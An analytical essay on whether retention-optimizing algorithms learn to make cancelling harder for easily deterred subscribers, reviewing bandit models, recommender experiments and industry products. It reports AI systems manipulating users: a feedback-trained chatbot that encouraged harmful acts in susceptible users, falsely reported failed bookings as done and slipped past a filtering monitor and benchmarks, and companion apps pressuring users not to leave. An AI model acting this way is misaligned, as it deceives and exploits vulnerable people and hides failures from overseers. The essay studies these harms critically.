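In *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021) give every user a "patience budget". Each push past the user's tolerance threshold uses up one unit, and the user leaves when none remain. The platform can use up some of this patience to find the threshold. If a user accepts a push of 0.3 and objects to one of 0.6, her threshold is between the two, and the platform can choose its next push accordingly. The best choice then differs from user to user. How long a user waits for personalized treatment depends on the size of the patience budget and does not increase with the number of users.

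Cancellation reverses part of the pattern in these models, where a user who has had enough leaves and the platform loses money. A user who gets fed up with the cancellation process stops clicking and keeps paying. The service has also learned something about her and can try the same exit process on her again. The company is therefore in a position much like the one in which Johari and Schmit found aggressive policies to be best.

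The quantity c is what restrains the company at the exit, and how strongly it does so depends on which losses it measures. Complaints may go to a different department, and a former subscriber who decides never to return leaves no record of that decision. If the reward doesn't include these losses, they won't affect how the program behaves.

### Repeated attempts and longer horizons

People who give up often try again, and the system can use the earlier attempt to predict how easily they are deterred. Suppose all 1,000 people in the example get the short exit the first time. About 56 fail to complete it, and 40 of those are easily deterred. If the two types are equally likely to try again, someone making a second attempt has about a 71 percent chance of being easily deterred, compared with 20 percent for someone making a first. That is far above the 23 percent threshold at which the long exit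 starts to earn more reward than the short one, so the system will give people the long exit on their second attempt.

A bandit can do this too if its inputs include earlier attempts. Unlike a bandit, a reinforcement learner can also account for the way a discount teaches people to click "cancel" again, and offer it less often. It could also learn from a pause offer by tracking what people do when the pause ends.

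If each screen is a separate action, a reinforcement learner can also adjust the exit while the subscriber is going through it. Among phone viewers who click "cancel", 47 percent are easily deterred, but the share falls to about 24 percent among those who reach the sixth step, because most of the easily deterred have dropped out by then. If each extra screen added to the company's costs by making people angrier, the learner could let a subscriber go once she had clicked quickly through two or three screens, and keep adding screens for someone who hesitated. Fewer persistent users would then face a long exit, and a larger share of the extra screens would go to people who give up.

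A system that optimizes for long-term reward could also act before a user clicks to cancel. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a social network's recommender system that learns to recognize when users are about to log off and shows them something to keep them there. They compare this to a pop-up with a plea not to close a tab. A subscription service could do the same in the days before a renewal.

But a longer horizon can also discourage friction, because some of its costs take months to appear. Suppose $6 of the $8 in the example is value lost because people are less likely to come back. A bandit with a thirty-day reward leaves out that $6, so it uses an effective c of $2 and gives everyone the long exit. A learner that tracks people for two years counts the full $8 and gives the long exit only to phone viewers. If former subscribers were valuable enough to push c above $15.19, it would give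 the long exit to nobody. A longer horizon can therefore turn sludge for everyone into personalized sludge before it removes it entirely.

R may also shrink over time. Someone who gave up at the fourth screen may try again next month, so she may be worth less than someone who chose to stay. In the example, the long exit stops paying even for phone viewers if those who stay after seeing it are worth less than about $19 each, while those who stay after the short exit are still worth $30. Repetition can also weaken the tactic. Ebbes and colleagues found that customers responded less to promotional texts as they received more of them, and that their responsiveness took more than eight weeks without contact to approach its earlier level.

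*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) identifies another reason for restraint. It models an app that chooses content to maximize long-run revenue and cannot influence users once they drift away. The paper uses "friction" to mean the difficulty of getting such users back, which is almost the reverse of a hard exit. More of this friction usually lowers the app's revenue but can increase the time users spend there. When lost users seldom return, a small increase in satisfaction keeps enough people to justify showing content that earns less.

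By this reasoning, a streaming service whose former subscribers rarely come back should work harder to please its current ones. In the model, however, the service cannot obstruct cancellation. A company that can keep dissatisfied subscribers by making them click through six screens to cancel has less reason to satisfy them, at least until they manage to leave.

### Is a bandit too short-sighted to manipulate?

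Gilbert and colleagues argue that contextual bandits are less worrying than full reinforcement learning. A bandit does not account for its effect on later situations, so it does not need to plan how to change people, and they conclude that such algorithms are "not optimized to be manipulative". They concede that reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want, is still a risk, but they consider it smaller for bandits, which cannot plan to manipulate people over longer periods.

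The argument works for harms that build up slowly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a recommender system would have to shift someone's habits over many recommendations to make them addicted. A program that scores each recommendation separately cannot credit the first one with what happens after the hundredth.

Sludge doesn't require any such change. The easily deterred users in the example were already that way before they clicked "cancel", and the long exit doesn't change them. The policy makes money from this existing tendency, and the reward arrives after one decision. A program that ignores its effect on a user's future state therefore loses no profit by doing so.

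Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive supports this reply. Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Giving a phone viewer the long exit increases the average reward by $4.28, so the incentive exists even when the program looks only one step ahead. They add that a system may fail to act on an incentive, for instance because it has too little data or training. In the example, a week of exploration is enough for the program to learn to act on it.

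A single choice by the bandit can also send the user through a long sequence, such as six screens that a designer arranged so that each offer follows from the last. Because the designer has already planned the sequence, the program only has to learn which users it works on.

Gilbert and colleagues could answer that this is reward hacking, which they allow for, and that they use "manipulative" only for plans to change people over time. If so, much of the disagreement is about the meaning of that word. But their reassurance about the size of the risk doesn't apply to exits. A short horizon protects users from harms that reward the system only after a delay, whereas a hard exit is rewarded within a billing cycle and most of its costs come later. In the example, the bandit that looked only thirty days ahead gave the long exit to all 1,000 people, and the learner that looked two years ahead gave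 it to 300.

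## Experiments in which learning systems singled out susceptible people

The closest experimental counterparts to the invented phone viewers in that example are a few simulated users of a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on users' ratings. It learned to give harmful replies to the few users who rewarded them and ordinary replies to everyone else. The experiment is evidence that a system can learn to single out susceptible users, but none of them was trying to leave a service, so it didn't test whether a system would learn to obstruct their exit.

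The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model from Meta. In most settings, another copy of that model played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, retrained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works with single ratings like these, which companies get from users for free. Nobody instructed the chatbot to manipulate anyone. Its replies varied at random, and training favoured the variations that scored well, much as a bandit algorithm learns from the exits it tries.

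Another language model wrote about 128,000 openings for the conversations, in four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal, and likes approval | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see | To report success falsely, cast doubt on the plan or ask for more details |
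| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, and enjoys it if they do | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first runs, every user's ratings rewarded harmful replies. Before training, the chatbot had behaved well except in some of its advice about risky activities. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

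### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get good ratings from them by behaving harmfully. Everyone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem is unlikely to be gameable, so in the therapy setting the researchers added users who preferred sound advice and reduced the share of gameable ones. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while responding properly to the other 98 percent. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share fell.

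The arithmetic resembles that of the two exits, except that bad ratings take the place of c. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would get bad ratings from 98 percent of users, and one that encouraged nobody would miss the best ratings from the other 2 percent. A chatbot scores highest by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the 2 percent.

Each conversation in the therapy setting consisted of one message and one reply, so the chatbot was in effect a contextual bandit. It learned to exploit gameable users without the long-term planning that worried Gilbert and colleagues.

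### How the chatbot told users apart

The chatbot received notes on each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. The notes covered the user's age, job, history and habits of thought, and ended with character traits. These traits implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the other users were independent.

To test the effect of character traits, the researchers changed only those traits in one gameable user, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who was struggling to stay awake at work. A chatbot trained with 10 percent gameable users told the original user to take a small dose, but when his traits were changed, it challenged his belief that he needed the drug to do his job.

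Williams and colleagues worried that describing someone as gullible comes close to telling the chatbot whom to target, so they ran four more versions without that description, each with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one, the notes differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users had items such as a lucky red armband, and the others had items such as a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster from these notes than from the ones about gullibility. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may take extra care with someone described as gullible.

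Colour, like watching on a phone, was a proxy, but a perfect one. The other versions gave weaker clues. Two removed the notes, leaving only what users wrote. When gameable users' messages were clearly different, for instance because they were looking for permission, the chatbot again learned quickly. When the messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled after one exchange but not after two. In the last version, both groups' openings were identical, so the chatbot could distinguish users only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of the others.

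Those last error rates matter when the susceptible group is rare. When half of all users are gameable, rates like these mean that about 79 percent of the people who get harmful replies are gameable. If only 2 percent of users were gameable and the error rates stayed the same, the figure would be about 7 percent, and most of the other people who got harmful replies would give bad ratings. Training would then probably make the chatbot more cautious, and the researchers expect the error rates to depend on how common gameable users are. The 2 percent result came from a version with clear clues in the notes, so it doesn't show what happens when susceptible people are both rare and hard to recognize, as they might be at a streaming service.

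### Safeguards and tests

A company would presumably try to stop its chatbot from encouraging theft. Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed general safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data, harmful behaviour did not fall much.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the plainly harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline cases that remained.

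In the booking setting, filtering led to something closer to sludge. The assistant stopped telling users that failed bookings had gone through and instead learned to steer them away from booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York in bad weather. The filter missed many of these replies, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. These replies are also harder for users to catch than false confirmations, since someone with a false confirmation will eventually find out that there is no ticket.

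Questions about the weather and requests for more details both add steps between a person and what they want. Nobody had written those steps in advance. A chatbot trained to retain subscribers could learn to reply similarly when someone asks to cancel, and a ban on false statements might make such replies more likely.

The comparison is limited because the booking tool always failed, so the extra steps concealed a failure and didn't stop anyone from getting a ticket they could otherwise have had. The error message the assistant received also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which may have made discouragement an easy reply to find by chance.

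Standard tests missed most of the change. The researchers ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The scores often barely moved, even for models trained only with gameable users. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data to the training improved some scores, but the harmful replies in the therapy setting continued. A general test may include nobody who resembles a gameable user, so it doesn't trigger the replies that the chatbot gives only to such users.

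Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful across the settings after the same kind of training, although the researchers put less effort into tuning it. The 2 percent result comes from Llama.

### How far the chatbot result carries

Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful replies. Their experiment therefore tests what training does when such people exist and cannot show how many there are. They respond that a small minority is enough for a model to learn the harmful behavior, and that repeating the training with real users would be expensive and could raise ethical problems. They also point to a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which a model rated by real people learned to convince them that wrong answers were right.

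The reward is a bigger difference. A rating records whether someone liked a reply, whereas a retention reward counts the woman who gives up canceling at the fourth exit screen as a success, even if she disliked all four screens. If the company let her rate the exit process and trained the program on such ratings, the program might learn to shorten it. Ratings would not be a reliable safeguard, though, because the people who gave in to Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive design were not unusually annoyed.

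The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the short runs. The researchers blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Their evidence supports the idea that a program can learn which exit to give which user, but gives much less support to the idea that it can adjust every screen to the user's last response.

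### Recommenders that shifted simulated users

An earlier paper, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), studied longer sequences of recommendations in a small simulated political news feed. In each session, the recommender system (the program that chooses what appears in the feed) made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and earned a point for every click.

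A "strong left" user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking any other. Each right-wing article made this user more likely to click left-wing ones later, up to a 75 percent chance. That rule simplifies a finding that real social media users can become more partisan when they see opposing views.

With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they clicked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing ones, which they did click. It learned to do the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists got articles that matched their initial preferences throughout, because the program had no useful way to change those preferences. It followed the same routine with users it had not encountered in training.

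This program gave up clicks now to make someone more profitable later, which a bandit cannot do. But it gained little over a simple comparison program, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for that reason, because repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy even though harmless ones earned about as much reward. Their learning method converges on the policy with the highest reward, so even a slight advantage would be enough for it to settle on manipulation.

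Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how recommendations shift users' tastes. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A program trained for long-run engagement pushed users towards those tastes and scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a program that optimized only one step ahead. Judged by the users' original tastes, however, the first program's recommendations scored −0.08 and the second's 1.99. The second program also shifted users' tastes, though less, so optimizing only one step ahead protected users only partly.

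The researchers then penalized recommendations that suited a user's new tastes better than the original ones. They also penalized recommendations that suited the new tastes better than those the user would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, about 30 percent below the unpenalized program, and value as judged by users' original tastes rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a program would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they caution that real settings may differ. The simulated users also began with similar tastes, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether such programs single out susceptible people.

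Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extended the political feed so that articles could pull users' beliefs closer as well as push them away, and users could leave if they saw too much that didn't interest them. A program trained with the ordinary reward, which gave a point for any click and took one away when a user left, shifted beliefs little on average. Sparr then trained two programs to manipulate users, rewarding one only for clicks on extreme articles and the other only for clicks on moderate ones.

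| Program | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for extreme articles | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for moderate articles | 51% | 23% |

Both manipulative programs moved beliefs in the intended direction, and both lost more users than the program with the ordinary reward. In this simulation, a reward that counted departures therefore discouraged manipulation. However, users could leave whenever they liked, and no program could control how hard it was to leave.

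The ordinary program still served some people worse than others. It rarely offered far-left or far-right articles, and it treated users with those views like more moderate ones. The users with extreme views clicked less and left more often. A learned policy can thus be worse for a minority without exploiting any weakness, because the program never learns to serve them well.

### Learned steering of real people

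In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether a program could learn to steer people's behaviour. They first trained a neural network to imitate how people behaved in a simple task. A second program, the adversary, practised on this imitation and learned how to push it towards a chosen behaviour. The researchers then tried the adversary on new participants recruited online.

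In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but people chose its target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards.

The adversary achieved this through timing. Simulations suggest that it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person never saw most of them. It could also adapt to a player's habits. When a simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, the adversary placed the other square's next reward on the round of that return.

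In a second task, participants had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about the individual. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In a third task, people decided over ten rounds how much money to entrust to the adversary. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings repaid generously at first and nothing at the end. One rewarded for a fair outcome left the two sides with more equal earnings than random repayments did.

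Dezfouli and colleagues trained each adversary on records of people doing the ordinary version of a task, and it then worked on people who were not in those records. A subscription service could similarly use records of past cancellations to build a model that imitates its subscribers, then test cancellation processes on that model. The records would need to include responses to different cancellation processes, because such a model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its data.

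The researchers directly rewarded the adversaries for steering participants, so these experiments don't show that a system would steer people without being asked to. Participants also had only small sums at stake. The adversaries adapted to each participant in two of the three tasks, but the paper's main results are averages, so they don't establish that some people were reliably easier to steer than others.

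### Training on sales and engagement since 2025

Newer work uses rewards closer to the ones companies care about. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models gained sales, votes and engagement, but their sales pitches also began to misrepresent products, their campaign messages became more inflammatory, and their posts included disinformation, such as an inflated death toll.

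The rewards did not specify any of these tactics, so El and Zou add evidence that unwanted tactics can come from commercial rewards as well as from thumbs-up ratings. Their main findings concern how well messages did with audiences, so they have less bearing on whether a model learns to identify the customers most likely to believe a false claim.

Some companies already train on what real users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models in production whose reward comes mainly from a model of which replies people prefer. A smaller part comes from models trained on live conversations to predict how users will behave. The developers use these predictions because they can't train directly on engagement figures, and give them less weight because the behavioural data remain noisy even after extensive filtering. Such noise could also make it harder for a system to learn which users are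 susceptible, though a large service can offset some of it with more data.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports a live test at Pinterest in which engineers penalized recommendations that led only to a "shallow closeup" of an image. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were getting worse among users outside the platform's core group. The paper attributes this to differences in how people use the service.

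The Pinterest users who fared worse became less likely to return, so measuring their retention separately exposed the problem. Sludge would be harder to find this way because the people it harms keep paying, which raises their group's retention.

### What the experiments have and have not joined together

The experiments support different parts of the mechanism:

| Work | Who responded | Did the reward ask for steering? | Did treatment depend on the individual? |
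|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | No | Yes, with as few as 2% gameable |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Simulated users | No | Yes, after a period of profiling |
| Carroll and colleagues | Simulated users | No | Little to go on, as users began alike |
| Sparr | Simulated users | Only in two programs | Yes |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Real people | Yes | In two of three tasks |
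| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | No | Main results are for audiences |

None of these experiments combines real people, a reward that wasn't explicitly for steering them, and a policy that treated susceptible individuals differently. None of them let a learning system choose how many steps a person must take to leave a service, either. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested extra steps on real people, but no program learned from the results.

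The least certain part of this argument is how well a service could recognize the people who would give up. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot notes that clearly separated the two groups. A real service may have much weaker clues, as the newspaper that Miller and colleagues studied seems to have had. If a service had no useful signal, the same training would tend to give the long exit to everyone or to nobody.

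## What is known about retention systems in use

Outsiders can't easily judge whether real services have good enough clues. Companies rarely publish what their retention software has learned, so the evidence comes mostly from product documentation, sales material and outsiders' tests. A complete case of learned personalized sludge would need evidence that the software learns from a retention reward, bases its choice on the individual user, has at least one option that makes leaving harder, and gives that option more often to easily deterred users. Chargebee, WeightWatchers, News UK, Apple's App Store and several companion chatbots each show part of this, but none shows all four.

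### Chargebee's learned routing

Chargebee's Smart Routing comes closest to learning personalized sludge. When someone clicks "cancel", a model sends them to whichever of a business client's existing exits is most likely to "deflect" the cancellation. These exits combine offers, other content and "loss aversion", meaning reminders of what the customer is about to lose. Chargebee first trains the model on a small share of the client's cancellations, and the client can increase that share if the model deflects more of them than random assignment or the client's own rules do. When the client adds or removes an exit, the model adjusts how many people it sends to each one, based on how well each performs.

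The documentation therefore shows that companies can buy a system that is rewarded for retention and learns which exit to give each customer. Whether some exits are harder than others depends on the client. The software can choose a harder path if a client has set up both a one-question exit and a six-screen exit, but not if the exits differ only in the size of the discount. Chargebee does not report in this documentation how long its clients' exits are or which customers get which exit. It reports that in early tests its models generally did better than hand-written rules, with less effort, but gives no figures. That result could come from better-matched discounts or from longer exits for people who give up on cancelling.

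Deflection is also a crude measure because it leaves out the cost of annoying people who cancel anyway, which was c in the earlier example. If Smart Routing uses only this measure, it should treat customers differently only where different exits work best on different people. A related feature, Smart Offers, picks the best offer by "customer-specific retained revenue potential", according to Chargebee's *Become an industry leader in customer retention*. Two people who are equally likely to give up could then get different treatment because one pays more.

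A client needs at least 1,000 cancellations a month to use Smart Routing. The streaming service in the example had 1,000 a day and needed about a week to find its pattern. A client with 1,000 a month would need seven months to collect as many results. Its model would therefore probably learn which exit works best overall long before it found a weak proxy for giving up, unless it experimented more or learned from several clients' customers at once.

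### Learned retention without a longer exit

WeightWatchers kept more customers after it made cancelling easier. Lilly describes the project from a product designer's perspective in *From Cancel Flow to Growth Engine*. Many subscribers had joined on cheap plans lasting six to twelve months and cancelled when the plan renewed at a higher price. The old cancellation process gave them a long survey, and 18 percent accepted the offer that followed. The team halved the number of steps, dropped the survey and opened with a list of features the subscriber had used and some they had not tried.

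A bandit algorithm then chose the final offer. It could vary the discount, point people to coaching or meal tracking, and change the emotional framing, for example between "stay on track" and "don't miss out". In a 30-day test, acceptance of the offers rose to 27 percent, the share of people who stayed doubled, and revenue from retained customers rose by 300 percent.

This is evidence that pursuing retention does not always lead to longer exits. The team wanted to keep customers, and a two-step exit with a learned offer beat a longer one. But the team changed the exit and introduced the bandit at the same time, so the results can't show how much each contributed. People also fixed the length of the new exit, so the bandit could not test whether further questions would have kept some subscribers from leaving.

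The result also covers only one month at one company, and it was reported by someone who worked on it, without the number of subscribers. The effect on lifetime value, the total a customer pays before leaving, was 1.5 percent. That is much smaller than the 300 percent, partly because lifetime value also covers people who never tried to cancel.

The most useful predictor of retention that Lilly reports is whether people had used the product in the previous week. Those who had were more likely to stay. Predicted interest also outweighed naivety at the newspaper that Miller and colleagues studied. If interest is the easiest thing to infer from the available data, a bandit algorithm will mostly learn who still likes the service.

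The team had found in interviews that people were leaving because they felt they had failed. Offers to "get back on track" worked much better than a discount with a message saying they were missed. Such an offer might help someone resume a programme they value, or it might keep them paying out of guilt. Lilly reports that feature use rose noticeably among people who stayed, which favours the first possibility, but gives no figure.

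Sellers of cancellation software often advertise that their products don't add friction. One seller, Chargebee, published a testimonial from the software company Unbounce describing a test in which half of the customers who wanted to cancel online got Unbounce's old survey and half got Chargebee's cancellation process. A former director at Unbounce says the company learned that it could "deflect cancellations without introducing friction." Vendors choose their testimonials, so this is weak evidence about the typical client, but it shows that a client can keep more customers without wanting to make cancelling harder.

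News UK, the publisher of *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*, used a learning algorithm to retain readers before they tried to cancel. Digiday's *News UK used personalized newsletters to cut subscriber churn in half* describes the algorithm, called James, which chose the articles, timing and frequency of emails for each reader. The publisher tried it for a year on 300,000 people, including 117,000 subscribers, and 49 percent fewer of them cancelled than in a control group. News UK wouldn't disclose its cancellation rate, so the absolute reduction is unknown.

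James worked best on readers who used the newspapers least. The News UK trial had much of what a test of personalized sludge would need: real customers, a control group, treatment that varied by person and a stronger effect in one identifiable group. But it put no obstacle in the way of readers who wanted to leave. They could delete the emails or opt out of them, as 15 percent did, and the cancellation process stayed the same for everyone.

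### Apple's messages to people who are cancelling

In early November 2026, Apple told developers they could now show messages to people cancelling subscriptions through the App Store, as AppleInsider's *Subscription apps will get another chance to talk you out of cancelling* (2026) reported. Each app can have up to ten messages, according to Bergmann's *Apple startet Retention Messaging* (2026). A message can describe the subscription, show a picture or offer a discount. Developers set the criteria for who qualifies for a discount, such as how long someone has been paying.

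Sources disagree about whether Apple's retention messages add a step to cancellation. When the plan became public in 2025, AppleInsider's *developers can now try special offers to persuade subscribers to stay* called it "an extra step". Apple's *What's new in App Store* tells developers that the messages work "without adding additional friction to the cancellation flow". According to Apple's developer documentation, *Retention Messaging API*, the message appears on a confirmation page after the subscriber taps "Cancel Subscription", and a second tap on a button with the same label completes the cancellation. AppleInsider noted that subscribers already had to confirm. In Awakan and colleagues' terms, the message therefore adds one prompt but no steps or inputs. That is a small addition for someone who ignores prompts, but Apple has made it available to every subscription app in its store.

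Most subscribers who reach Apple's page for confirming a cancellation go on to cancel, even when offered a discount. Apple's *Explore Retention Messaging in App Store Connect* (2026), a talk for developers, defines the "save rate" as the share of subscribers who keep their subscription after reaching this page. Retention messages raised the rate by an average of 1.4 percentage points, which Apple equates to an 82 percent increase, so it must have risen from about 1.7 to 3.1 percent. Promotional offers raised it by 5.5 points, or 223 percent, which implies a rise from about 2.5 to 8 percent. The much larger effect of offers suggests that price influenced subscribers more than reminders did. However, Apple describes no control group and says that results varied between developers.

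A subscriber can also count as a save without being persuaded to stay. *Apple Retention Messaging*, documentation from Superwall, which helps developers run these messages, counts a save whenever a subscriber doesn't cancel within 24 hours. If the woman at the streaming service saw a message on Wednesday and put off the decision until Saturday, she would count as a save. A developer who trained software on this number would reward it for delaying decisions as well as for changing minds.

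Apple offers developers a second version in which they could do such training. The developer's own server, rather than the App Store, picks a message for each subscriber in real time. According to RevenueCat, another company that sells this service, it does so within 700 milliseconds. Apple grants access to this version only on request. Apple's query to the server includes the product, the customer's language and region, and an identifier for the subscription, but nothing about behaviour. But the developer can use the identifier to look up its own records, which may include months of use and earlier offers.

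Retention software could learn which words or discount to show each subscriber on Apple's cancellation page, but it couldn't add steps to cancelling. Apple controls the page and keeps the cancel button on it, so every subscriber can leave with the same number of taps. Apple also tells developers not to upload misleading or inaccurate content.

Bergmann objects that the offers reward people who try to cancel, while loyal subscribers keep paying full price. Subscribers who notice may start clicking "cancel" to get a discount, a habit that a bandit algorithm optimizing only for short-term results would miss. Apple lets developers limit this by basing eligibility for an offer on when someone last used it.

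### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The strongest evidence of software discouraging users from leaving comes from companion apps, which sell friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when someone says goodbye. A goodbye ends a conversation rather than a subscription, but like a click on "cancel", it warns the software that the user is about to leave. In three collections of chat records, people said goodbye in between 11 and 23 percent of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

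The researchers tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the users, chatting with each companion for four exchanges and then sending a stock farewell such as "It's time for me to head out." Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
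| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps. The share for all 1,200 farewells, including those to Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is 31 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also implied that leaving would hurt them, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or role-played holding the user back.

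De Freitas and colleagues then tested these replies in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in total. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could end the conversation with a button or continue for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges from an imaginary app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it.

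| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intent to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

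The finding that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times is based on the number of messages people sent after a reply that hinted at one more thing. The increase is so large partly because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no messages. The hint kept people in the conversation for about 80 extra seconds.

Much of this engagement came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite to the chatbot. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed longer or wrote more. A company that trained software on message counts would reward it for replies like "Are you threatening me?".

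Resentment might restrain such a company from using some tactics. Three of the five significantly raised people's stated intent to quit, the grabbed arm most of all. The hint about one more thing kept people longest and did not raise intent to quit. A system whose reward accounted for lost customers could therefore learn to drop the grabbed arm and keep the hint. But participants were rating a fictional app, and people who see the same hint every evening may come to resent it.

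The study gives little evidence of personalization. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had only four exchanges to learn from, and the results are averages for each tactic. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so a company could use it on everyone without learning anything about them.

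### Were the farewells written, prompted or learned?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies came from optimization, developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a product. A developer may have instructed the chatbot to be clingy, or training may have favoured replies that kept people talking. The model could also have learned to reply this way from the stories and conversations in its original training data, where people often protest when someone leaves.

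Users create characters on Character.ai. If someone writes a possessive boyfriend and other people choose to talk to him, his protests when they say goodbye may be part of the fiction they wanted. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so some of the differences between apps may come from the characters.

Flourish sent none of these replies, which shows that a company can avoid them but not what caused them in other apps. Its developers might have written different instructions, used different training or both. Commercial incentives alone also don't easily explain why the five commercial apps ranged from 13.5 to 59 percent, since all of them earn money from engagement.

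*CharacterFlywheel* describes rewards used in production, and manipulation emerged in experiments by Williams and colleagues, so it is at least possible in practice for a companion to learn retention tactics from training. Neither work traces a real companion's response to a goodbye back to its training. To do that, researchers would need to send the same goodbyes to versions of one model from before and after engagement training, with the same instructions and the same character.

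### Choosing chatbots by how users respond

A chatbot could also develop ways of keeping users without being trained on retention, if its makers tested several versions on the public and kept the one people returned to most. Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, argues that A/B tests can favor chatbots that keep users by means other than helping them. People return to a chatbot that solves their problems, but they may also return to one that flatters them or leaves a conversation unfinished. A count of returning users doesn't show why they came back.

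This route is slower than a bandit, which can learn from every click, because a company that tests eight versions a month chooses only once in that time. But each version is a whole model with thousands of behaviours learned in earlier training, so one choice can introduce behaviour that a bandit would have taken a long time to find.

The test compares averages, but the winning version can affect people differently. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible to some tactic, and a new version raises the share of them who return by 50 percentage points while changing nothing for anyone else. If half of all users returned before, 51 percent do now. With 100,000 people on each version, that difference is more than four times its standard error, so the company would see a clear improvement. It could not tell from the average that the whole gain came from 2 percent of users.

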